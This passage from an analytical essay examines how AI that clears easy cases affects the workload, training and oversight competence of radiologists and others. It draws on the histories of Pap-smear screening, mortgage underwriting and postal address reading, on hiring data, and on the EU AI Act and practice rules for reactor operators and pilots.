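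Companies that sell AI make larger claims. Rad AI says its report-writing product saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. Its co-founder Jeff Chang told Hardner (2026) that saving an hour a day could raise productivity by 25% or more. But a radiologist who does nine hours' work in eight is only 12.5% more productive, so the rest of the gain would have to come from something else. New "AI-native" practices, built around AI from the start, also claim to make radiologists more efficient and sometimes to diagnose patients better, according to WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026). To support those claims, the practices would need to publish how many scans their radiologists read per hour and how many errors they make, compared with ordinary practices reading similar scans.

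### When someone else takes the simpler scans

British hospitals already lose simpler scans to outside readers, though these readers are people, not AI. Private companies read about 28% of the NHS's CT scans and 24% of its MRI scans. The Royal College suggests that hospitals tend to send out the simpler ones, which may increase the mental strain on their own consultants and leave fewer suitable scans for trainees. More than half of department heads worry about the effect on training.

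Sending scans away also creates work. Nine in ten department heads are concerned about extra tasks such as double-checking the outside reports. The College thinks this partly reflects distrust of outside reports, whoever wrote them, since about three in ten NHS consultants also work part-time for the companies that provide them. A hospital that doesn't trust its AI could likewise lose some of a gate's savings to double-checking.

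The comparison with a gate is imperfect because hospitals don't use a confidence score to choose which scans to outsource. Nobody has separated the effect of harder scans from that of general overwork, either. But Parikh and Lexa raise a similar concern about AI, warning that reading only very complex scans all day could be stressful.

### Employers who want AI to read first

Some American hospital executives want to replace radiologists' work with AI. In March 2026, Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, said they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if the rules allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that under his proposal for breast screening, AI would read every mammogram first and radiologists would check only those it flagged as abnormal. Since most mammograms are normal, AI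 would handle the vast majority without a radiologist. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, called the idea a potential "game-changer".

David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, told the same audience that when its AI gives a negative result to a woman not at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If 50 in 10,000 of these women have cancer, the AI misses about 6% of the cancers. Radiologists miss cancers too, so 6% could be a good rate, but it doesn't show that the AI is better than they are. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that reading by AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients. His claim also goes further than the evidence, since some screening trials found low miss rates.

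Katz was describing savings he hoped to make after a change in state regulations, not jobs he had already cut. His comments are still a warning against treating today's shortage as proof that employers will always want more radiologists, because hospitals have a strong reason to automate when staff are expensive and scarce.

### Why these records don't test a gate

About 30% of US radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One, and doctors read almost all American scans. Fox News Radio's *AI Eases Nevada's Severe Radiologist Shortage* (2026) reports that Nevada has nine radiologists per 100,000 people, compared with about 13 nationally, and that clinics there use AI for administrative work while doctors make the final diagnosis. UK law still requires a person to sign every report. Employment has therefore stayed strong while AI mostly assisted radiologists, and we can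 infer little from this about what would happen if AI took over whole scans.

Even a widely used gate might not show up in national figures. If reading takes 48% of a radiologist's time and X-rays take up a fifth of that time, a gate that saved 15% of the time spent on X-rays would reduce her total work by about 1.4%. That reduction would be hard to notice in a year when complex scans grew by 9%.

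Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that removing the easier work from a profession raises its pay and reduces its employment relative to other jobs. American radiologists' pay has risen, but so has their number. Neither trend is evidence for or against the theory, because AI has not yet removed much of radiologists' easier work, and growing demand and a limited supply of training posts would also raise their pay.

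British radiologists' work has become harder because doctors have ordered more complex scans, which rose from 22% of all scans in 2019 to 28%. Someone who simply compared pay before and after AI began clearing scans could mistake the effect of such a change for the effect of AI. A better test would compare breast radiologists in countries that let AI clear mammograms with those in countries that don't, allowing for differences in the number and type of scans they read.

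## What happened in earlier occupations that kept only the cases machines could not handle

Radiologists still read nearly every scan, but in three other occupations machines began taking some of the cases in the 1990s. In the United States, machines cleared some cervical smears, approved some mortgages and read some handwritten addresses, and passed the rest to people. Records of this work go back as far as 30 years, much further than any study of AI. None of these changes was an experiment, though, so it is hard to separate the machines' effects from those of other changes at the time.

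### Cervical smears that nobody reads

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a slide of cells that a laboratory checks for cancer or early signs of it. Cytotechnologists, who are trained to examine the slides, pass suspicious ones to a doctor. At first, a machine called AutoPap only rechecked slides they had already found normal. Its maker, NeoPath, then asked the FDA to let the machine screen slides before anyone had seen them. FDA advisers rejected the request in 1996, and the company returned with data on about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *Neopath's Autopap*. The FDA approved this use in May 1998.

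AutoPap combined many measurements of the cells into one score. According to *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, it marked the least suspicious slides "no further review" and sorted the others into five ranks. The FDA's approval, reproduced in the device database BEUDAMED, let it release up to 25% of the slides it processed and required it to select at least 15% for a second human review. US rules already required laboratories to rescreen 10% of slides, but the ranking let them choose those where a mistake was most likely.

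*FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, in Oncology NEWS International, reports that in a trial of more than 25,000 slides, AutoPap reduced both missed disease and false alarms compared with ordinary practice. As in the Spanish mammography trial, the additional disease must have been found through how people read and rechecked the remaining cases. The second reviews checked people's work and gave a laboratory little information about what the machine had missed in the slides it released.

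*How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006) describes two American laboratories that released about 20% of their slides. A third released about 18% because it excluded slides from high-risk women, which the original approval did not cover. Many European laboratories released as many as 50%. When the FDA extended its approval to a newer kind of slide in 2001, it kept the 25% limit, so regulation seems to have limited coverage in the United States more than the technology did.

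David Wilbur, one of the doctors Titus interviewed, thought the gate made staff more vigilant because a larger share of the remaining slides were abnormal. But the share rose only slightly. If 5% of slides are abnormal and the machine releases a fifth of all slides, all of them normal, then 6.25% of the remaining slides are abnormal.

Many laboratories chose a different kind of automation. According to *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening*, the first widely adopted machine-learning system for primary screening was a rival to AutoPap. It directs a person to 22 areas of each slide, so somebody still looks at every slide. AutoPap therefore affected only some of the country's cytotechnologists, and took away at most a quarter of their slides.

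### Cytotechnologists since 2005

Americans who read smears take an official proficiency test each year, so the number of cytotechnologists tested roughly measures how many do this work. The table combines CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results* with its more recent *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*.

| | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists tested | 6,530 | 5,898 | 4,912 | 4,254 | 3,939 |
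| Share who passed | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

The number tested fell by 40% in 20 years. Roberson, Russell and colleagues (2025) report a 27% decline, but the official table they cite shows 38% by 2023.

AutoPap probably caused little of this decline. It could release only up to a fixed share of slides, so it would have reduced the work once, but the number of cytotechnologists kept falling for two decades. Laboratories were also short of staff when they bought the machine. Gene Pawlick, who ran a large Californian laboratory, told Titus that the released slides were "a godsend" for that reason.

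Changes in screening explain more. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer, and laboratories can now test for the virus directly, which lets women go longer between screenings. The American Society of Cytopathology (2018) traces its concern about the workforce to 2001, when HPV testing, new screening rules and the closure of training schools began to change the profession. Since 2020, the American Cancer Society has preferred HPV tests alone as the first step, although the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP, 2025) objects that this does not reflect the situation of many US laboratories.

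British laboratories have gone further. They test every sample for HPV first and prepare slides mainly from the positive ones. Four of the laboratories in the British Association for Cytopathology's *Cervical Cytology Workforce Survey 2024* (2024) received a total of 1.44 million samples and had about 193,000 slides to read, or 13%. The virus test handled the other 87%, more than three times AutoPap's American limit. The Biomedical Scientist's *Change for Cytology* predicted that the change would close about 80% of the laboratories that did this work. Yet at least three of the four laboratories reported a staff shortfall in 2024. Specialists can therefore be in short supply even after most of their work has gone, if they leave the profession as fast as the work disappears.

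American cytotechnology training shrank faster than the workforce. Roberson and colleagues report that new certifications fell by about 56% from 2005 and that 18 training programmes remain. Some programmes had fewer than three students a year, and Crothers blames closures on the programmes' cost and on administrators who wrongly concluded that HPV testing had made cytotechnologists less necessary. More recently, enrolment has recovered to 182 students, pay has risen modestly, and cytotechnologists have taken over some of the pathologists' duties. Accounting clerks went through roughly the same change, becoming fewer but gaining broader jobs and better pay. For cytotechnologists, however, a shortage of pathologists could have produced this result even if machines had not taken the cases they could handle.

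The steady pass rate is mildly reassuring about skill, but it can't rule out deskilling, because the weakest readers may have left and a very good reader can get worse and still pass. It also doesn't separate readers whose laboratories used AutoPap from those who read every slide.

### Mortgages that underwriters no longer see

A mortgage underwriter judges whether a borrower is likely to repay. In 1995 Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from American lenders, introduced Loan Prospector, a system that makes this judgement from data on past loans. It rates each application "accept" or "caution". According to *Freddie Mac Guidelines*, an accept rating frees the lender from some liability. After a caution rating, an underwriter has to review the borrower's credit history, ability to pay and property, and look for strengths that offset the risks.

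Gates, Waldron and Zorn of Freddie Mac, in *Automated Underwriting* (2003), compared the system with human underwriters on nearly 1,000 loans made in 1993 and 1994 under an affordable housing scheme. They ran the 1995 and 2000 versions of the system on the same loans, then checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind on their payments by 2001. In the table, 1 is the average late-payment rate for all the loans. The combined rates are calculated from the study's results.

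| | 1995 version | 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted by the machine | 45% | 87% |
| Late payment among accepted loans | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Share left to people | 55% | 13% |
| Late payment among loans left to people | 1.6 | 3.1 |

When the machine and the underwriters disagreed, the machine was usually right. Loans that only the 1995 version accepted had a late-payment rate of 0.21, compared with 1.75 for loans that only the underwriters accepted. Overall, the loans underwriters accepted did slightly worse than those they had doubts about (1.03 versus 0.96). These figures may understate the underwriters' skill, because the sample contains only loans that a lender actually made. Underwriters may have been much better at spotting applications that nobody should have approved, but the study had no way to track those.

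Between the two versions, the share of loans left to people fell by more than three-quarters, and the loans still left to them were about twice as risky. Better predictions were only part of the reason, since late payment among accepted loans more than tripled, so the newer version also accepted riskier borrowers. When an organization reports that its machine handles a larger share of cases, it may have a better machine, a lower threshold or both.

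Lenders had a financial incentive to keep files away from underwriters. Gates and colleagues cite an estimate that automated underwriting saved up to $1,500 a loan, and a Bank of America executive who complained of "many manual processes eating around profitability". Freddie Mac now gives loan officers feedback on applications, which it says helped nearly 100,000 more borrowers qualify in less than a year. Some of the human work on a doubtful file may therefore be finding out how to get the machine to accept it.

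These figures don't show how many underwriters lost their jobs, and employment totals from the period would be hard to interpret. Loan Prospector handled 40,000 loans in 1995 and 40,000 applications a day by 2003, partly because low interest rates led many people to refinance. Even a lender that referred a much smaller share of applications to underwriters could have needed more of them during the boom, then fewer when rates rose.

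Freddie Mac could check its machine without relying on underwriters' skill by seeing whether borrowers repaid their loans. That check takes years, and it can't identify good borrowers whom lenders turned away. The records in the study also end well before the housing crash of 2007–08, so they don't show how the system would perform in conditions it had not seen.

### Addresses that computers could not read

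In 1991, the US Postal Service began sending pictures of addresses its machines could not read over telephone lines to remote encoding centres. Operators there typed enough of each address for a machine to print a barcode on the letter. The Postal Service expected better technology to make the centres unnecessary, but by 1995 it had given up on a phase-out date, according to *Postal Service* (1995), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog. The Postal Service planned up to 75 centres to handle 23 billion images a year, and GAO estimated that they would need at least 17,000 operators.

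The work was easy for people, though hard for computers. Operators had to process 650 images an hour, or one every five and a half seconds. Initial training at a new centre lasted 12 weeks. A union agreement allowed temporary staff, who earned $9.74 an hour, to do up to 70% of the work, while permanent staff started at $11.44. As with the inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's study, openings were plentiful and pay was modest.

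Computers took years to become good at reading handwriting outside the laboratory. USPS's *Remote Computer Reading* (1991) reports that early equipment found the basic postal code on more than 35% of handwritten letters in tests. Yet the computers in use in 1997 sorted only 2% of hand-addressed mail (Mayer, 1999, *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*), though progress was fast after that.

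| | Addresses read by computer | Encoding centres |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1999 | 53% of handwritten ones | 55 |
| End of 2000 | 72% of handwritten ones | 32 |
| 2005 | – | 15 |
| 2024 | About 99% of all addresses | 1 |

The closures in 1999 and 2000 are the clearest case of a gate removing jobs in any of the three histories. The Postal Service closed 42% of its centres in a little over a year. USPS's *2000 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* (2001) attributes the closures to computers getting better at reading addresses. During 2000, the share of handwritten addresses that computers couldn't read fell by about a third, from 43% to 28%. A lack of mail can't explain the closures, because total volume grew by 3.1% in 2000 and individually posted first-class letters fell by only 2.6%. In 1999, a manager told Mayer that the Postal Service could no longer shrink the centres just by waiting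 for people to leave.

Later closures are harder to attribute because people also wrote far fewer letters by hand. USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) gives both reasons for the closures. The last centre, in Salt Lake City, has more than 730 employees and receives about 2.3 million images a day, or about 840 million a year, which is less than 4% of the volume GAO had expected.

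The surviving centres stayed open partly by taking on different work. USPS reported that by 2005 they were receiving images of packages and of mail for people who had moved, and that each kind required a different way of typing the address. Salt Lake City also took over some of the more difficult work from centres that closed.

Operators could not check the machine's confident answers because they saw only the addresses it had failed to read. The Postal Service had other ways to control mistakes. Its 1999 contract for better address readers rewarded the supplier for lower error rates as well as for reading more addresses, and a letter carrier may notice when a letter is for the wrong street. Once a machine has released a smear, nobody later in the process has a comparable chance to notice a cancer on it.

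### How quickly the remaining work shrinks

A rise in coverage from 98% to 99% halves the work left to people, just as a rise from 50% to 75% does. To make up for a rise in coverage, the total number of cases has to grow by a factor of

(1 − old coverage) ÷ (1 − new coverage).

| | Change in coverage | Total cases must grow to |
|---|---|---|
| US smears with AutoPap at its limit | 0% to 25% | 1.3 times as many |
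| Handwritten addresses, mid-1999 to end of 2000 | 53% to 72% | 1.7 times as many |
| Freddie Mac's test loans, 1995 and 2000 versions | 45% to 87% | 4.4 times as many |
| Smears in four British laboratories with HPV testing | 0% to 87% | 7.5 times as many |

Coverage rose much faster in some of these jobs than in others, and technology was only part of the reason. Freddie Mac and the Postal Service could move their own thresholds, and both saved money whenever a machine took another case. American laboratories had to stay within a limit set by the FDA, and a mistake could lead to a woman's death. Radiology is more like the laboratories, so a gate might clear the same modest share of scans for years. But in British laboratories, a different test made most of the slides unnecessary, and a forecast based only on how well machines read slides would have missed that change.

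## Evidence on how juniors gain the experience that supervisors need

The first cytotechnologists and underwriters to handle only the cases a machine passed on had learned their jobs when people still handled every case. Those who joined later had to learn from the cases the machine left. No study seems to have followed beginners from their first day behind a confidence gate until they became supervisors. The closest evidence comes from payroll records, fieldwork in hospitals and software teams, and a few small studies of trainee radiologists.

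### Why beginners need easy cases

Beginners usually start on easy cases because they make fewer mistakes on them and a senior can check their work quickly. In the invented X-ray department, suppose a senior radiologist takes as long to check a trainee's report as to read the film herself, and has an hour a day for checking. In that hour she could check about 59 of the films the gate clears, but only about 27 of those it leaves. A trainee may learn more from each harder film, but only if she knows enough to make a sensible first attempt.

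A gate also weakens the reason to hire trainees, because it takes over some of the simple but useful work that, in Garicano and Rayo's theory, juniors do in exchange for training. The damage from hiring fewer trainees takes years to appear. Suppose a hospital group has 100 senior radiologists, loses 5 a year and replaces them with the 5 trainees it hired six years earlier. If it starts hiring only 4 trainees a year, it will still have 100 seniors after six years, but 94 after twelve. Those 94 may be enough if the gate has reduced the work. If they aren't, the group will have to wait another six years for new trainees to qualify.

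### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI and uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

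The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left or lost their jobs. Those who were hired can still gain experience, so the danger is that young people who weren't hired never develop the skills.

Young people's employment fell in occupations where, judging by conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, people mostly have AI do tasks for them. There was no similar decline where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. An AI that takes only the cases it is sure of does those cases itself, so this arrangement has more in common with the first kind of use. But the records don't show whether AI took the easy cases, or whether the young people who were hired learned less.

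Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as early indicators, not as estimates of AI's effect. The table shows how much faster young workers' employment grew in the least exposed fifth of occupations than in the most exposed fifth, before and after the researchers adjusted for other possible causes.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
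| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

With all three adjustments, the gap could be due to chance. The adjustment for education matters most and is the hardest to interpret. If the pandemic left graduates less prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI. But AI may be especially good at the formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect.

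Researchers also disagree about how much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring is due to remote work, which may make employers less willing to take on beginners. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounts for much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data and still found a link with AI.

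Part of the decline reversed an unusually strong period for exposed occupations early in the pandemic. Of the roughly 30-point fall since mid-2020, 13 points returned them to their earlier position, which they had reached by November 2022. Young workers in these occupations have continued to lose ground for more than three years since. Interest rates do not explain the recent decline well either, because they stopped rising and then fell while the gap continued to widen.

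A more serious problem is that ADP's clients may not be typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations. The evidence of weak junior hiring in office professions is therefore fairly good, but these figures give little reason to expect the same in hospitals.

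### Why Danish employers look different

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on which employers had adopted AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, and linked the answers to government records of jobs and pay. They found no significant effect of AI on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

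Early-career jobs had declined in several of these occupations in Denmark too. But the share of early-career workers had fallen no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Even allowing for the margin of error, adoption could explain at most about 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in that share, or less than a quarter.

The American and Danish results can both be right because they compare different things. Suppose every accounting firm cuts its junior jobs by 10%, whether or not it uses AI, while junior jobs in construction hold steady. Comparing accounting with construction shows a 10% gap, but comparing accounting firms that use AI with those that don't shows none. The cuts could have a cause unrelated to AI. They could also happen because firms expect AI to do the work soon, or because clients use AI instead of paying an accountant. Humlum and Vestergaard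 raise the possibility that firms froze hiring in anticipation of AI, though they think AI has had little effect on workers who don't use it.

The Danish records also end in December 2024, a year and a half before the American ones, and cover chatbots, not systems that finish cases alone. They make it unlikely that firms' own use of chatbots caused most of the early decline in Danish junior jobs, but they provide much less evidence about employers who have since given AI whole cases to handle.

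Chatbots may even help some newcomers. Danish users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support and office work, which people can start without formal qualifications. Jobs can also change while pay and hours stay the same. Where employers had promoted chatbots, about 17% of users reported new tasks, including checking AI output.

### Surgical trainees who kept their jobs but lost practice

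Trainees can lose practice without losing their jobs, as Matthew Beane found in American teaching hospitals. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he spent two years comparing how trainees learned traditional and robotic surgery at five sites, and interviewed people at 13 leading hospitals about surgical learning.

In traditional open surgery, trainees learned well by gradually taking on more of each operation. Robotic surgery left them much less to do. Trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice", Beane told UC Santa Barbara, his university.

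Only a minority of trainees became competent in robotic surgery, and they did so partly by getting around the approved way of learning. *Robot-assisted surgery leaves new surgeons without crucial skills, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that they specialised in robotic surgery too early, before they were competent in general surgery. They also rehearsed away from the operating table and took on work near the limit of their ability with little supervision. A hospital that looked only at these trainees might conclude that its training still worked, when it had come to depend on unusual persistence and some risk to patients.

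Beane's study of surgical robots shows that a tool can reduce trainees' practice simply by making the senior less dependent on their help. The study is not evidence about confidence gates, because a surgical robot doesn't decide cases. But a gate could have a similar effect if a senior radiologist no longer needs help with clear films and so stops handing any to trainees.

### What developers need to know to supervise AI

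Software developers increasingly supervise AI agents, which write and change code with some independence. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about this work in mid-2025. Much of the supervision took place before the agent wrote any code. Developers set limits on what the agent could change, planned the solution with it and broke large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They also had to spell out requirements that an experienced colleague would take for granted, such as security. A beginner who has never built a similar system may not know which requirements are missing.

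Checking the finished code was difficult even for these developers. One said of code an agent had written, "my understanding of it is very surface level". Some read every line of important code, but many assumed the agent had followed its plan, trusted code that passed its tests, or skimmed the changes for anything odd.

Developers relied on the AI most in areas they knew little about. One said he usually had to trust the model when it used a library he had never worked with. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and they "looked legit". If experienced developers defer to AI outside their own field, juniors may defer to it in almost all their work, because nearly everything is unfamiliar to them.

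That last step is an inference, since Dhanorkar and colleagues did not interview juniors or measure missed errors. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at the researchers' company, Microsoft. At least 13 had been programming for seven years or more, so they had learned to write code before agents could do it for them. Their interviews show how people use that experience to supervise AI, but not whether someone could gain it by supervising AI from the start.

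### Trainee radiologists and AI

In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) argues that radiologists can't safely hand a task to AI unless they understand the task well enough to notice the AI's mistakes. They also need to know what a tool is for, which patients its developers tested it on and where it tends to fail. Wu recommends showing trainees cases that AI got wrong, and having them read each scan before they see the AI's answer.

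Wu mainly worries that AI will do the difficult parts of interpretation, so trainees never struggle with them. A gate instead leaves trainees the cases that are difficult for AI. But Wu also says that experienced radiologists developed their judgement by seeing thousands of normal scans as well as thousands of abnormal ones. With a gate, trainees would see fewer plainly normal scans.

*Learning from the machine* tested an arrangement much like the one Wu recommends. Eight trainee radiologists looked for five kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays. After 150 films, the researchers divided the trainees into two groups of similar ability and experience. One group read the next 200 films with AI as a second reader, and the other read the same films without it. The researchers concluded that AI assistance was not an effective way for trainees to learn. With so few trainees and films, they could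 easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Still, reading first and then seeing the AI's answer may protect trainees' independence without teaching them much.

Trainees' results with AI are a poor guide to what they have learned. AuntMinnie describes a 2026 study by Schramm and colleagues in which 12 doctors diagnosed brain scans with help from a language model that relied on their descriptions of the scans. The least experienced doctors gained most, but the model was more accurate when it used descriptions from more experienced doctors. Trainees' diagnoses could therefore improve with AI even if the trainees were not learning to make the observations the AI relies on.

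### Adding junior reviewers without enough senior ones

An organization that gets more work to check may find it easier to recruit junior reviewers than senior ones. At scientific conferences, for example, reviewers assess individual papers, and area chairs weigh the reviewers' conflicting opinions and help decide which papers to accept. Gan and Gan collected figures for two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. The submissions per reviewer are calculated from these.

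| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 | NeurIPS 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | 15,671 | 21,575 |
| Reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | 13,640 | 20,518 |
| Area chairs | 624 | 823 | 1,393 | 1,663 |
| Submissions per reviewer | 0.81 | 0.63 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Submissions per area chair | 11.6 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

From 2024 to 2025, submissions to ICLR rose by 59.8% and the number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs rose by only 31.9%. Each area chair therefore had more papers to decide on average, even though there were fewer papers per reviewer. To keep the 2024 ratio of submissions to area chairs, ICLR would have needed about 997 area chairs, 174 more than it had. One reason the number of reviewers grew faster is that a rule requiring authors to help with reviewing took effect in 2025, and it did not apply to area chairs.

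AI did not necessarily cause the rise in submissions, and the figures don't show that decisions got worse. They count people, not hours or expertise, so they can't show whether 14 papers are manageable. Tomašev and colleagues argue that organizations similarly need to find out how many AI agents one expert can supervise without becoming too tired or missing too many errors, and that the answer depends on the task.

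### Whether simulation can replace routine work

Routine work may not be the best way to train, because trainees see only the cases that happen to arrive. Suppose a disease appears in one film in 1,000. A trainee who reads 5,000 films a year would see it about five times, whereas a teaching collection could show her 50 examples in a day, along with the results of later tests. The films that the AI clears are still in the hospital's archive, so trainees could practise on those too.

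The simulation research that Gan and Gan cite supports this for specific medical skills. Gan and Gan also point out that an organization can preserve a skill without preserving every task that people used to learn it from. Surgical training has moved in this direction. CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, describes a class in which trainees who had previously assisted at the patient's bedside practised with the surgical robot's controls. The class lets trainees find out where they are struggling when little is at stake, though their comments about it don't show how well they will operate on patients.

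A teaching collection also needs plenty of normal films. A trainee who learned mainly from striking examples of disease might flag too many healthy patients, as the Swedish radiologists did when half of the mammograms showed cancer. She would also need practice at things that are hard to put in a collection, such as discussing an uncertain result with the patient's doctor.

AI could make practice more efficient. Wu suggests that it could analyse thousands of a trainee's past cases, more than any human teacher could review, find patterns in her mistakes and create exercises for her weaknesses. But the AI's feedback is only as good as its answers. If its confidence is well calibrated, it could teach her a lot about the cases it clears, but much less about the ones she will have to handle herself. She would need later test results or feedback from a senior to learn from those.

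Simulation also costs money. If a trainee spent three minutes on each of the 280 normal films that the hypothetical gate correctly clears, she would need 14 hours, while the gate saves a radiologist less than five. A trainee's time is cheaper and she would probably need to read only some of the films, but the hospital would have to pay for practice that used to be part of the day's work.

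## Rules and tests meant to keep human overseers competent

When people no longer get practice from their daily work, their employer may not pay for it unless a regulator requires it. American regulators require nuclear plant operators and airline pilots to have a minimum amount of recent practice. The European Union's AI Act requires competent overseers for some AI systems but sets no minimum amount of practice for them.

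### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a company that makes such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, as published on ai-act-law.eu, organizations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

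Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should keep that competence once AI does the routine work. A hospital might train its radiologists once, before it installs a gate, and argue that it has complied. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that training and instructions had not prevented the bias, even in experts. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the makers of AI and doesn't deal adequately with design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A radiologist with too many films to read may accept bad advice from the AI even if she knows about the bias.

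Article 14 does not rule out a confidence gate. It requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, oversight must suit the risk, the context and how independently the system works. A company can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer, because under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system?*, 2026).

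None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would normally apply to a chest X-ray gate. Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A gate that a private hospital installs in 2027 might therefore never have to meet the oversight rules. The same regulation also weakened a broader duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organizations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

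Regulators will also need a way to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that a hospital had named an overseer and sent her on a course, but only an experiment could show that she catches errors.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

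The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F* requires operators of American nuclear power plants to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. Operators must also take an operating test every year and practise handling a list of rare events. They practise some, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, every year and others, including the failure of an automatic control system, every two years. They can do this on a simulator.

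The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days, in the type of aircraft they will fly or in a simulator.

| | Minimum practice | Test | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Operating test every year, written exam at least every two years | 40 supervised hours |
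| US airline pilots | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Set by separate rules | Three supervised take-offs and landings, one with a simulated engine failure |
| Overseers under the EU AI Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

A minimum number of shifts would do little for a radiologist who works behind a gate, because she already reads films all day but sees hardly any of the plainly normal ones that the gate clears. The list of rare events is a better model because it makes people practise what their ordinary work leaves out. A hospital could require each radiologist to read a certain number of plainly normal films a year.

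In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published optional rules that are less prescriptive than the existing ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Under one of these rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program*, a plant proposes how much practice its operators need and the Commission approves the plan. Operators take an exam at least every 24 months, and those who fail must stop work until they have retrained and passed.

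The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* sets no minimum number of shifts and no fixed interval between exams for operators of plants designed to handle accidents without relying on them. Requiring less practice of these operators is reasonable if the designers are right about how little the plants depend on them. A regulator who applied the same reasoning to AI would let overseers' ability to take over decline most where the AI seemed most reliable.

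### The 2016 audit of manual flying

A pilot can meet the 90-day rule and still fly very little by hand. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time, and in January 2013 it encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual practice. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had not checked whether airlines had done so and was "not well positioned to determine how often air carrier pilots manually fly".

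The auditors found similar gaps in how airlines taught pilots to monitor automation. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it beyond listening for the phrases pilots call out to each other. Industry experts suggested testing whether pilots notice a changed autopilot setting or a drift from the flight path.

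The audit is nearly eleven years old, so it is poor evidence about the FAA today. But it still shows that a regulator can recommend practice without knowing whether anyone does it. Practice should be easier to track in hospitals, because their software can record who read each film.

### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

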